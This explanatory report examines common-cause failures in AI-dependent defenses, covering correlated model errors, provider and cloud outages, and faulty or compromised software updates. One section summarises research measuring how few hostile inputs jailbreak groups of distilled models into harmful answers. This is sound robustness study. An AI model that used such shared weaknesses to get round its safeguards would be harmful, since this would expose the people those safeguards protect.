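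Comparing the responses' meanings did not help, since the score was 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for the most distant. Two models can apparently say different things and still make the same mistakes. The relationship with compression is fairly weak, with a rank correlation of about −0.2 after adjusting for accuracy and meaning, and even the most distant pairs shared more errors than the baseline predicts. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a panel of distant models works better than a panel of close ones. The method needs only a model's outputs, so a defender could try it on commercial models whose inner workings are secret.

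### How many independent models is a panel worth?

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which AI traders bet on the answers to questions. In one version, all ten traders were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The errors of any two copies had a correlation of about 0.70, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The researchers concluded that the ten copies had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

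That figure comes from a formula that is simple to derive. Suppose N models each make an estimate, each error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, so that their covariance is ρσ². The variance of the average error combines N variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] ÷ N² = (σ² ÷ N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If the errors of n models were independent, the variance of their average would be σ² ÷ n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of independent models:

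n = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For ten models with ρ = 0.70, this is 10 ÷ 7.3, or about 1.4. As N grows, n approaches 1 ÷ ρ, so a thousand copies would also count as about 1.4. In the simulation, markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies answered between 66% and 70% of the questions correctly, while one copy alone got 70%.

The limit of 1 ÷ ρ resembles the limit in the beta-factor model, where adding pumps cannot reduce the chance of losing them all below βQ. For rare failures, ρ nearly equals β. The two pumps in the earlier example, with β = 0.1 and Q = 0.01, have a failure correlation of 0.099. Motor-driven pumps at US nuclear plants have a beta factor of about 0.02, whereas the correlations between AI models here are mostly 0.4 or higher. The comparison is rough because benchmarks concentrate on hard questions, while the pump figure comes from routine tests and operation.

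Mixing models from different developers helps somewhat. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between small models from four developers, which would make ten of them equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. They attribute much of the correlation between copies of a model to preference training, in which developers train a model toward answers that people or other models prefer. In one family of models, the correlation rose from 0.56 before this stage to 0.80 after it. This comparison is between copies of one model, so it does not show that preference training makes different developers' models converge. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, so the results may exaggerate how often models err together.

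Panels of AI judges, which grade the output of other models, show a similar overlap in their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between nine judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these may be cases where the human label was debatable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two quite different kinds of AI judge tend to be wrong in the same cases. It lists similar training and disagreement among the human raters as possible reasons, but its data could not separate them.

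Weaker models can add useful variety. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), errors by leading AI judges from different providers correlated at 0.42, about the same as errors by several versions of Google's Gemini. Six leading judges were equivalent to only 1.9 independent ones, and adding five less accurate models that anyone can download raised this to 3.8. But the larger panel's votes were not always more accurate, presumably because the weaker judges made more errors.

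*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, models from three different companies. The models estimated probabilities for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Many of the questions had closed before the models were trained, so the answers may have leaked into the training data. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were correct and extremely confident. Excluding these raised the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78.

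The main problem with these figures is probably how error is measured, rather than leaks. Spiro defines a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so the errors of all three models include the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters pick numbers around 50%, with independent random variation (a standard deviation of 20 percentage points), and half of the events happen. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, even though their forecasts are unrelated. Correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 therefore do not show that the models share blind spots. A better test would measure how far each model departs from the Metaculus crowd, which was much more accurate than any of them.

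A pair of better models can be safer even though, as Kim and colleagues found, better models share more errors. If each model is wrong with probability q and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both are wrong with probability q² + ρq(1 − q). Two models that are each wrong on 30% of cases, with ρ = 0.4, are both wrong on 17.4%. If better models cut the error rate to 5% but raise ρ to 0.6, both are wrong on only 3.1%. However, the second model catches only about 40% of the first one's errors in either case, while an independent second model would catch 70% in the first case and 95% in the second. Assuming independence would therefore underestimate how often both models are wrong by a larger factor for the better pair.

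### Weaknesses inherited from a common teacher

Attackers look for the inputs that a defense handles worst, so models can share weaknesses that error rates on ordinary questions do not reveal. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) propose measuring these weaknesses with systemic adversarial robustness. This is the smallest number of different hostile inputs that together defeat a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the number of models in the group. If the chosen share is all the models in a group of eight, the value is 1/8 when one input defeats them all and 1 when each model needs its own input. Testing the models one at a time would not distinguish these cases, because an attacker can defeat every model in both.

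Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used the measure to study distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Distillation is a common way to pass on skills cheaply. DeepSeek, for example, distilled DeepSeek-R1 into versions of two other companies' models, Qwen and Llama. The study compared groups of models before distillation, after distillation from DeepSeek-R1, and after further distillation from a Claude Opus model. A model counted as defeated if it gave a harmful answer to a harmful request.

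In a varied group of eight models, the average number of inputs needed to defeat all of them fell from 5.4 to 4.1 after the first teacher and to 3.8 after the second. In a group of six, five of which were Qwen models, it fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7. Tests of individual models would have missed much of this change. In a group of ten small models, the systemic measure for defeating 85% of the group fell by 15%, while the robustness of individual models fell by about 5%.

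Some of the decline may come from the extra training itself, regardless of the teacher. Comparing a group that learned from one teacher with a group that learned from several would help settle this. The measured values are also upper limits, since a better search might find fewer inputs that have the same effect. The study assumes an attacker who can inspect the models' internals, which is realistic for models anyone can download but less so for models that companies keep on their own servers.

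A shared teacher model is one of several coupling factors a defender may not see. Ghanem lists others, including training data, alignment procedures, and the software around a model. Using a second vendor removes some of these, but both vendors have probably trained their models on much of the same public text and code.

### From benchmarks to real defenses

Most of this evidence shows that different models tend to fail on the same question. Cyber, biological and information defenders ask their models different questions, so one weakness can affect all three only if it carries over from task to task. Some weaknesses probably do. A model that handles a certain language badly could miss a phishing email, a local report of an unusual illness and a false rumor written in that language. Corrupted training data could also cause failures across tasks, since every tool trained on it may have the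 same fault. But a model that knows little about a family of proteins may still be very good at recognizing malware. None of the studies above measured how often weaknesses carry over between defensive tasks.

The most relevant evidence comes from cybersecurity. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models, which found vulnerabilities in at least 62% of the programs and broadly the same coding errors across models. In other work that Ghanem cites, inputs designed to fool one classifier also fooled others to the extent that the classifiers had a similar structure. This is weaker evidence about commercial malware scanners because they combine several methods. Benchmark scores in this field can be misleading. One model's score for detecting vulnerabilities fell from 68% to about 3% once researchers removed duplicated and mislabeled examples.

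For content moderation, the closest evidence comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, which also tested judges on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety judgments about AI systems' answers. On this set, the six leading judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent judges, and adding the other five raised this to 3.11. These figures may not hold for a real platform, because social media posts are more varied than these answers and the people who write them often try to get around the rules.

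Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by up to 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' choices were unrelated, only about 0.3% of applicants would be rejected by all 20, but about 20% were. DNA synthesis companies also screen separately, but an attacker refused by one company can try another and needs only one of them to make a mistake. If ten companies each miss a dangerous order 5% of the time, the chance that at least one accepts it is 40% when their errors are independent and only 5% when their errors are identical. Using different models therefore helps defenders when an order has to pass several checks in a row, but it can help attackers when they can choose which check to face.

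The studies discussed here do not cover DNA-order screening or outbreak detection, and Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has directly measured whether models fail together when they write software, defend it and test it. One way to find out is to measure how often a checking model misses flaws made by the model it checks, and divide that by how often it misses flaws from an independent source. A ratio of 1 means the two models fail independently, and a higher ratio means they share blind spots. Defenders could similarly give several tools the same known threats and compare the share of threats that all of them miss with the product of their separate miss rates.

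This kind of test for independence works only when failures are fairly common. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot establish independence between programs that have to be extremely reliable. If two tools each miss one threat in a thousand and fail independently, they will both miss the same one about once in a million threats. Checking that would take several million examples, far more than defenders against engineered pathogens have.

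Many defenses also include tools that work differently from AI models, so they can catch threats that several models miss. Code analyzers apply fixed rules, and DNA companies compare orders with lists of known dangerous sequences. These tools only help if their rules or lists cover that kind of threat. Shared AI errors matter most for new threats, where defenders have the fewest examples to test with.

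## What do defenders lose when an AI provider or cloud platform goes down?

An outage is easy to notice, unlike a shared blind spot. The harm it does depends mostly on how long the defenders' work can wait and what gets past them in the meantime.

### Reliance on a few suppliers

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which considers AI from an insurer's point of view, estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold 80% of the market for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. It also estimates that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud provide about 60% of the cloud services that AI agents run on. The two markets overlap because Google is in both and Anthropic runs its models partly on infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

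Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2024) note in *Cloud Reassurance* that moving to a large provider generally improves an organization's basic security. Insurers told them that the cloud had probably made small losses rarer, but that the largest possible loss could now be much bigger. A single organization has little power over that larger risk. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on UK financial regulation, points out that individual firms can neither see nor fix a dependency created by many of them choosing the same supplier.

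Of the three kinds of defense, cyber defense relies most clearly on AI providers. The organizations in Project Glasswing use Anthropic's models to search their code, and a three-hour outage rarely matters to them because it only delays the search by three hours. An outage matters much more to a team that uses AI to sort alarms during a break-in, since the intruder keeps moving while the tool is down. The outage doesn't affect attackers who run a downloaded model on their own machines.

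There is less public evidence on biological and information defenses, so their exposure is partly inferred. A DNA company can compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences on its own computers. If it does lose its screening tool, it can hold each order until the tool returns, which engineers call failing closed. A social media platform that loses its AI filter has a harder choice, because holding back every post would shut the platform down. Most platforms would probably fail open and publish posts unchecked. Outbreak surveillance works over days, so it can tolerate a short AI outage, but it would lose more if the cloud platform storing its case reports failed.

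### The outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within 80 minutes. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) give the Pacific times and explanations, mostly from the companies' own status pages. SpaceXAI develops Grok, and many reports still call the company xAI.

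| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | Infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | About 6:30 a.m. | About 10:05 a.m. | Outage at its Memphis computing center |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 7:43 a.m. | Fix at 8:17 a.m., then more errors | Routing error |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, measured from the start of ChatGPT's problems to the end of Claude's. If the 8:17 fix restored ChatGPT for most users, the worst of the overlap was shorter, perhaps not much more than half an hour.

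A common cause is the most likely explanation for the Claude and Grok outages, which began seven minutes apart. Anthropic rents "all of the compute capacity" at Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data center in Memphis, and SpaceXAI apologized for the outage to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status log, shows that Anthropic had identified the cause by 6:41. The failure affected Anthropic's Opus, Fable and Mythos models but no Sonnet or Haiku models, which would be consistent with Anthropic losing part of its computing capacity. Cyber defenders using the Mythos line, which Project Glasswing relied on, could therefore have lost their main tool.

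But Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) points out that Anthropic has not said whether its fault was in Memphis. If Anthropic really uses all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs on other machines, so a shared fault would have to be in something that serves both, such as power or a network link.

ChatGPT's outage is harder to explain. According to ITPro, some users on X suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT. ChatGPT did fail last, and OpenAI's explanation does not rule this out, because heavy traffic can expose a routing fault. Software retrying failed requests could also have added to the traffic. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which a provider briefly returned errors to 100 AI agents. The agents all retried at the same fixed intervals, which overloaded the provider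 each time, and 25% of the requests failed permanently. A random delay before each retry avoids this. Pandey and Singh work for a company in this business, and their test shows only that such a surge is possible. Neither they nor OpenAI offers evidence that one happened on 3 September.

Coincidence is plausible because these services fail often. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that Ookla, a network-testing firm, counted the days when users reported problems at more than ten times a service's usual rate. Four major AI apps had a combined 51 such days in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. Claude had 39 of them, and the other three averaged four each.

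Suppose that each of these days had one outage, which began at a random time in the same eight busy hours. The chance that ChatGPT fails within 80 minutes after a given Claude outage is then

(4 ÷ 90) × (80 ÷ 480) ≈ 0.0074, or about 1 in 135.

With 39 Claude outages a quarter, this should happen by chance about once a year. If Grok fails as often as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok should fail within seven minutes of each other by chance only about once in five years. The inputs are rough because user reports are not the same as outages, but they suggest that the Claude and Grok outages were probably connected and that ChatGPT's may have been a coincidence.

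Earlier overlaps are consistent with this. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) describes a morning in June 2024 when ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity all failed. *ChatGPT and Claude down for users in global outage* (Moorhouse, 2026) reports another overlap on 20 April 2026. In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) found that failures at OpenAI and Anthropic follow strong weekly and monthly patterns. If the two companies' patterns coincide, chance overlaps are more common than the calculation implies.

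### Cloud outages

The AWS outage of October 2025 shows how backups can cause a failure. Programs find AWS's database service, DynamoDB, through DNS, the internet's address directory. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, three copies of a program, each in a separate group of data centers, keep these addresses current. On the night of 19 October, one copy fell far behind and replaced the newest list of addresses with an old one. A second copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted the list now in use. The database then had no address in AWS's Northern Virginia region, and the automation could not repair it.

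The three copies ran independently, but all of them wrote to the same record, so keeping them in different places did not help.

Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the disruption lasted fourteen and a half. The system that manages AWS's rented servers had lost contact with many of them and failed under the backlog when it tried to reconnect. Later, automatic health checks wrongly took working equipment out of service. Servers that were already running stayed up, but customers had trouble starting new ones. An emergency team that planned to rent extra computing power that morning might not have been able to.

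Some effects reached other regions. For about an hour and a half, users worldwide who relied on a common type of AWS login could not query Amazon's Redshift data service, because Redshift checked those logins in Virginia.

AWS does not name any hospital, health agency or emergency service among the customers affected. But people who called organizations using Amazon Connect, its call-center product, got busy tones, error messages or silence. A health hotline using Amazon Connect could have had the same problem. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists the messaging service Slack and the software company Atlassian among those affected. Security teams often use Slack and Atlassian products to coordinate during an attack, so an outage can hamper them even when their security tools still work.

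A year later, on 20 October 2026, a power event at a London data center disrupted 38 Google Cloud services. According to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026), the problem began in a single zone but interrupted card payments and transfers across Europe for customers of the banking app Revolut. It also disrupted Lloyds' banking app and court video systems. CityNews names no health or emergency service affected by this event, although hospitals lost email in the Microsoft 365 outage three weeks later. The London case is therefore better evidence of how far a local fault can spread than of harm to public safety.

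Customers can limit this kind of spread by keeping copies of their systems in several places. Pendleton and colleagues explain that the provider is responsible for the platform, while each customer decides where its data and programs run and how many data centers hold backups. Many smaller organizations reduced their IT staff when they moved to the cloud, so they may not have anyone who can make those decisions well.

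### Models withdrawn on purpose

Providers can also deliberately make a model unavailable. A suspension interrupted access to Claude Fable 5 after its launch in June 2026. The model was back in service by 5 August, when Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6182* (2026) shows errors on requests to it. In September 2026 OpenAI paused tool use by its most capable models. Tool use lets a model run programs and search files, so without it a model can comment on code but cannot test whether an attack on that code works. It is unclear whether the pause affected OpenAI's customers or only work inside the company.

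Developers also restrict their strongest cyber features to organizations they approve. This keeps the features away from some attackers, but the approved defenders depend on one company's permission and may have nothing as good to switch to.

An outage usually ends within hours because the provider is working to restore service. A provider that withdraws a model over a safety concern may keep it offline for weeks, long enough to disrupt even slow work such as searching code for flaws. Two providers could also withdraw their models at the same time, for example if both learned of the same danger or received the same government order, and a backup contract with the second would then not help.

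### Why two contracts may not give two services

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that most developers of AI applications keep backups ready with other providers, so that one provider's failure would not take down every application. This helps, but it did not work for everyone on 3 September. Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), a status page for Duke University's IT services, shows trouble with both the university's OpenAI and Claude services that morning. Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several providers, also had problems and blamed Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

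Separate services can fail together because they depend on the same underlying systems. *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok simultaneously hit by major outages* reports that SpaceXAI's separate connections for programmers using Grok in the eastern and western United States both failed, and only the European one kept running. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a proposal for spreading AI computing over many machines, warns that copies in different places may still depend on the same login service, software updates or source of models. Customers seldom know which of these their providers share.

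Buying one model through two sellers protects against some failures. In 2025 a fault corrupted some of Claude's answers on Anthropic's own service but, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, not on other companies' platforms that sell the same models. A second seller does not help if Anthropic withdraws the model. Even two different models may share errors, so Tieman and Markou caution that counting providers can overstate diversity.

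Switching to a backup provider can also go wrong. Many organizations use a gateway, a program that sends each request to whichever provider is working. *ContinuityBench* (2026) reports that existing gateways forward only the latest message, so the new model does not receive the earlier conversation. An analyst halfway through investigating an intrusion would get an answer from a model without the evidence gathered so far. The gateway is also a shared dependency. Pandey and Singh found a fault in one that dropped parts of conversations while reporting every request as successful.

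The beta-factor model gives a sense of how much these problems matter. ChatGPT had at least a partial outage for 5,185 minutes between February 2023 and August 2024, by Chu and colleagues' count, or about 0.6% of the time. Suppose that each of two providers is down 1% of the time, that a tenth of this downtime comes from causes they share, and that the switch to the backup fails one time in five. The fraction of time without any service is then

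0.00108 + (0.01 − 0.00108) × 0.2 ≈ 0.0029, or about 25 hours a year.

The first term is the chance that both providers are down, and the second is the chance that only the main provider is down but the switch fails. One provider alone would be down for about 88 hours a year, so the second contract is well worth having. But two fully independent providers with a perfect switch would leave defenders without service for only 53 minutes a year. Halving the shared downtime would lower the 25 hours to about 22, while reducing the switch's failure rate to one in twenty would lower the total to about 13.

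On these assumptions, the switch to a backup is the first thing to fix, and a defender can work on it without the providers' cooperation. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model from a workflow and checking that staff can finish the same task with the backup, without asking for new access or waiting for an engineer.

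## How does one supplier's faulty update or compromised software spread across sectors?

A faulty update breaks machines that belong to the supplier's customers, sometimes at thousands of organizations within an hour. The supplier may then have no way to reach those machines, whereas in a cloud outage the failed machines are the provider's own and its engineers can repair them. Security products carry this risk more than most software because they have deep access to the computers they protect and receive updates constantly.

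### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of intrusion. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one bad instruction can crash the whole machine. In 2024 customers could stay a version or two behind on the program itself, but Falcon also relied on small files describing new attack methods, which CrowdStrike sent to every customer at once.

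At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out one of these files to help Falcon catch the misuse of a channel that Windows programs use to exchange data. The company's root-cause report traces the failure to a mismatch that had been in Falcon since February, in which one part of the program expected 21 pieces of information for this kind of check but another supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon never looked for it. The July file was the first to require a particular value, which made Falcon read past the end of the list and crash Windows. CrowdStrike's checking tool had passed the file because it too wrongly assumed that Falcon would supply all 21 pieces.

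Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so most machines crashed again at each restart before they could download a corrected file. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but technicians had to start the others in a repair mode and delete the file, usually by hand. They also needed a recovery key for each encrypted disk, and some organizations kept those keys on servers that had crashed too.

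Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effect was much larger than that share suggests, because Falcon's customers are mostly organizations with a lot to protect. A single file from one company interrupted cyber defense, medical care and a major source of news on the same morning. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, canceled its non-urgent appointments and operations. Emergency call centers in Alaska had trouble taking 911 calls, the US Social Security Administration closed its local offices for the day, and the British channel Sky News went off the air for several hours.

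Jeffrey Tully and colleagues at the University of California San Diego tried to measure the damage to US hospitals in a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, using internet scans to see which hospital services stopped responding. Of 2,232 hospitals, 759 (34%) lost at least one service. The study counted 1,098 lost services, including 239 directly related to patient care, such as access to health records and fetal monitoring. More than half of the lost services came back within six hours, but about 8% took over two days.

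CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not checked whether these hospitals used Falcon, and that Microsoft's Azure cloud had a separate outage at about the same time. This is a fair criticism of the 34% figure, since some of the losses may have had another cause. But scans from outside cannot detect machines on a hospital's internal network, such as bedside computers, so the study also missed some of the damage.

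Falcon was itself a defense, and its failure took down the machines it was protecting, along with any other security tools on them, so a hospital that had bought a second product for the same computers lost both. A failed backup pump, by contrast, normally leaves the rest of the plant as it was. Using different products would have helped only if some of the hospital's machines had run without Falcon.

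If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty file to 1% of its customers and waited an hour, the file would have crashed at most about 85,000 machines before anyone noticed, instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases for these files and lets customers decide when to accept them.

### The SolarWinds compromise of 2020

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that large organizations use to monitor their networks. In 2019, intruders whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the company's systems. In early 2020 they planted software on the machines that build Orion from its source code, and this software added a hidden entry point to the finished program. SolarWinds then digitally signed the program as usual and, from late March, offered it to customers as a routine update.

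SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed the compromised update to its Orion software. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the intruders had exploited, or roughly 0.6% of those customers. The agencies included the Department of Homeland Security, which helps protect the networks of other civilian agencies. News reports at the time also named the National Institutes of Health, which funds most US biomedical research. The number exploited is a poor guide to the next such attack because, unlike an alpha factor for pumps, it reflects the intruders' choice, and they could have chosen many more.

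Nobody outside noticed for almost nine months, partly because the update carried a genuine signature. The hidden code also waited up to two weeks before contacting its operators, then disguised its messages as normal Orion traffic. The federal government's intrusion detection system missed the attack because it compared traffic with known signs of attack, and this one was new. FireEye, a security company, found the intrusion in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools. According to accounts at the time, the first clue was an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account.

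Staged releases would not have stopped this attack, because the update did nothing visibly wrong in its first weeks. Customers who were slow to install updates that spring escaped it. Delaying updates is generally bad advice because it leaves known flaws open, but installing every update immediately exposes a defender to its suppliers' faulty or compromised releases.

A smaller compromise of the same kind came to light on 16 November 2026. According to *‘It’s not fine’* in the Los Angeles Times, researchers at Report URI found malicious code in Optimizely, a tool that companies use to test different versions of their web pages. Its 178 users included CNN, the BBC, Fox News and NPR. The code apparently tried to steal visitors' card details and cryptocurrency payments. Because the tool can rewrite pages, an attacker could presumably also use it to change headlines at these newsrooms, where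 people might go to check a false story.

### The outages of 12 to 17 November 2026

The Optimizely report came in the middle of a week in which several large systems failed without any known attack. Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook and Teams, failed first. In July, Microsoft had begun installing a fix on its gateway servers, the machines that direct customers' traffic. The fix had a defect that, under some kinds of heavy load, made tasks queue for the same resource until the server froze. It ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because they used older hardware with fewer processor cores.

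On 12 November three ordinary conditions coincided. Teams traffic had moved onto the gateways that also handled email, planned maintenance had taken about 14% of capacity offline, and North American demand reached its daily peak. Servers froze, the system sent their traffic to the remaining ones, and more of them froze. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the gateway servers in North America were unresponsive at the worst point. A separate fault disabled the barriers between regions that should have contained the failure.

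The outage lasted nearly 24 hours. Restarted servers froze again under the waiting traffic, and Microsoft's normal rollback tools could not quickly reverse a change made months earlier. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists the company's security product, Defender, among the affected services. Some British police forces lost email and online crime reporting, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*. Microsoft had released the change gradually over several weeks, which would have limited the CrowdStrike failure but did not help here because the defect appeared only under a rare combination of conditions.

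On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the preliminary explanation that the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress on 1 December. A technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October but gave up. He tried again on 13 November and forced the installation through, unaware that the fiber-optic line he was connecting had a fault. This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, and the flood spread through the network. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Radio and radar became unstable at 17 of the country's 22 centers that control planes en route, according to KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure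 that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*.

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had trouble processing payments on 16 November and blamed a software bug in its own hardware systems. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* cites an FBI official who traced the bug to a software release that morning. Customers of other banks noticed delays too, but only in transactions with Chase.

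The next day Apple's App Store, Apple Music and other services failed after what the company called an internal update. The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) lost NSANet, the internal network on which its staff share classified information. The NSA mentioned only scheduled maintenance, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the failure to urgent patches for PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, after which some systems did not restart as expected. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that AI had helped find the two PHP flaws, and that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had issued a joint warning about them on 21 October. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted three days.

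### Simultaneous patching as a coupling factor

Three unnamed people told The Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately informed members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws caused that week's outages. Stanciuc (2026) relays this claim in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, but The Next Web, which published the article, did not verify it. The government's public position was different. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the events were "distinct" and "different in their causation", as Tucker and Toropin (2026) report in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*. Yet Clayton attributed the run of outages to many institutions patching and upgrading at the same time.

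Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's monthly batch of security fixes rose from about 170 in October 2025 to about 1,400 in October 2026. Most of the increase came after June, according to the monthly counts in ITHome's *同比增 1860.32%* (2026). Microsoft fixed 206 flaws in June, 622 in July, 974 in September and 1,411 in October. The October total was higher than that of the first eleven months of 2025 combined. November's batch, the second largest so far, came out two days before the Microsoft 365 outage. Microsoft credits AI with finding so many flaws, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

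Patches in such numbers can also cause damage. Microsoft had to issue an emergency patch in September to repair what that month's batch had broken, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws*. The PHP warning advised organizations that could not install the fixes to take their systems offline.

Nuclear engineers would classify a shared patching schedule as a maintenance coupling factor, like having one crew service both generators on the same afternoon. It can cause joint failures in two ways. One faulty patch can break every machine that installs it, as CrowdStrike's file did. Different organizations can also make separate mistakes while installing different patches during the same hurried weeks. The hurry makes these separate failures more likely to coincide, as the bad conditions did in the first section's arithmetic.

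So Rubio and Clayton could both be right. Company statements give the most immediate cause, such as a bug or a router problem, and these can look unrelated even when haste led to several of them. The NRC's failure database has the same limitation. But haste explains an outage only if it changed the step that went wrong, and for most of these outages there is no evidence that it did.

| Outage | Immediate cause | Why it spread within the organization | Link to hurried patching |
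|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Defect in a fix from July | Design: every gateway server ran the same code | Unlikely: the change was over three months old |
| FAA | Router installation on a faulty line | Design: incompatible routers on one network | Very unlikely: this was an equipment upgrade |
| JPMorgan Chase | Bug, reportedly in that day's software release | Not public | Unknown: the bank has not described the release |
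| NSA | Systems did not restart after patching | Maintenance: a campaign to patch PHP | Yes, according to Clayton |
| Apple | Faulty internal update | Not public | Unknown: Apple has not described the update |

The Microsoft entry leaves some room for doubt. KSL notes that Microsoft had not explained what the July fix was for. Microsoft's security fixes tripled that month. If this was a rushed security fix, the link would be stronger, but hurried work in July does not explain why the failure came in the same week as the others.

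### Common cause or chance cluster?

T.J. Marlin, the head of a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times that coincidence across so many critical systems was "statistically improbable". Whether it was depends on how often outages of this size normally happen. If they come at random, at an average rate of λ a week, the chance of six or more in a given week is

P(six or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24 + λ⁵/120)

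If large outages occur independently and average one every two weeks, the chance of six or more in a week is about 1 in 70,000, or once in roughly 1,350 years. If they average 1.2 a week, it is about 1 in 670, or once in 13 years. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* reports that the researcher Rohit Krishnan found this run to be the worst since August 2013, which is what chance alone would produce if large outages happen a little more than once a week.

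The formula also assumes that someone defined a large outage before looking at the week, but nobody did. Kerravala (2026), in *Six days, six outages*, leaves out the NSA but reaches six by including United Airlines and the business software company Workday, whose disaster recovery system had an unintended connection to its live databases. Others add the hotel company Marriott. A looser definition finds more outages in November, but it would also find more in any other week.

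Better evidence would come from the records that organizations keep when they change a system. For each outage, investigators could ask what had changed in the preceding days, which flaw the change repaired, and whether staff had shortened the normal tests to meet a deadline. The FAA's record is evidence against a common cause, because the technician chose 13 November to finish a job that had failed in October. That first attempt fell on the day of the PHP warning, which shows how easily unrelated dates can coincide.

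The NRC's analysts handle this kind of uncertainty by weighting the possibilities. Suppose, for example, that an analyst puts the chance that hurried patching contributed at 95% for the NSA, 30% each for JPMorgan Chase and Apple, 5% for Microsoft and 2% for the FAA. If these judgments are independent, the chance that hurried patching contributed to at least two of the five outages is about 52%. If the JPMorgan Chase and Apple releases had nothing to do with security, the chance falls to about 7%. If both were rushed security patches, and so each gets 95%, it rises to about 99%. The change records at JPMorgan Chase and Apple could therefore come close to settling whether these five outages included a common-cause failure.

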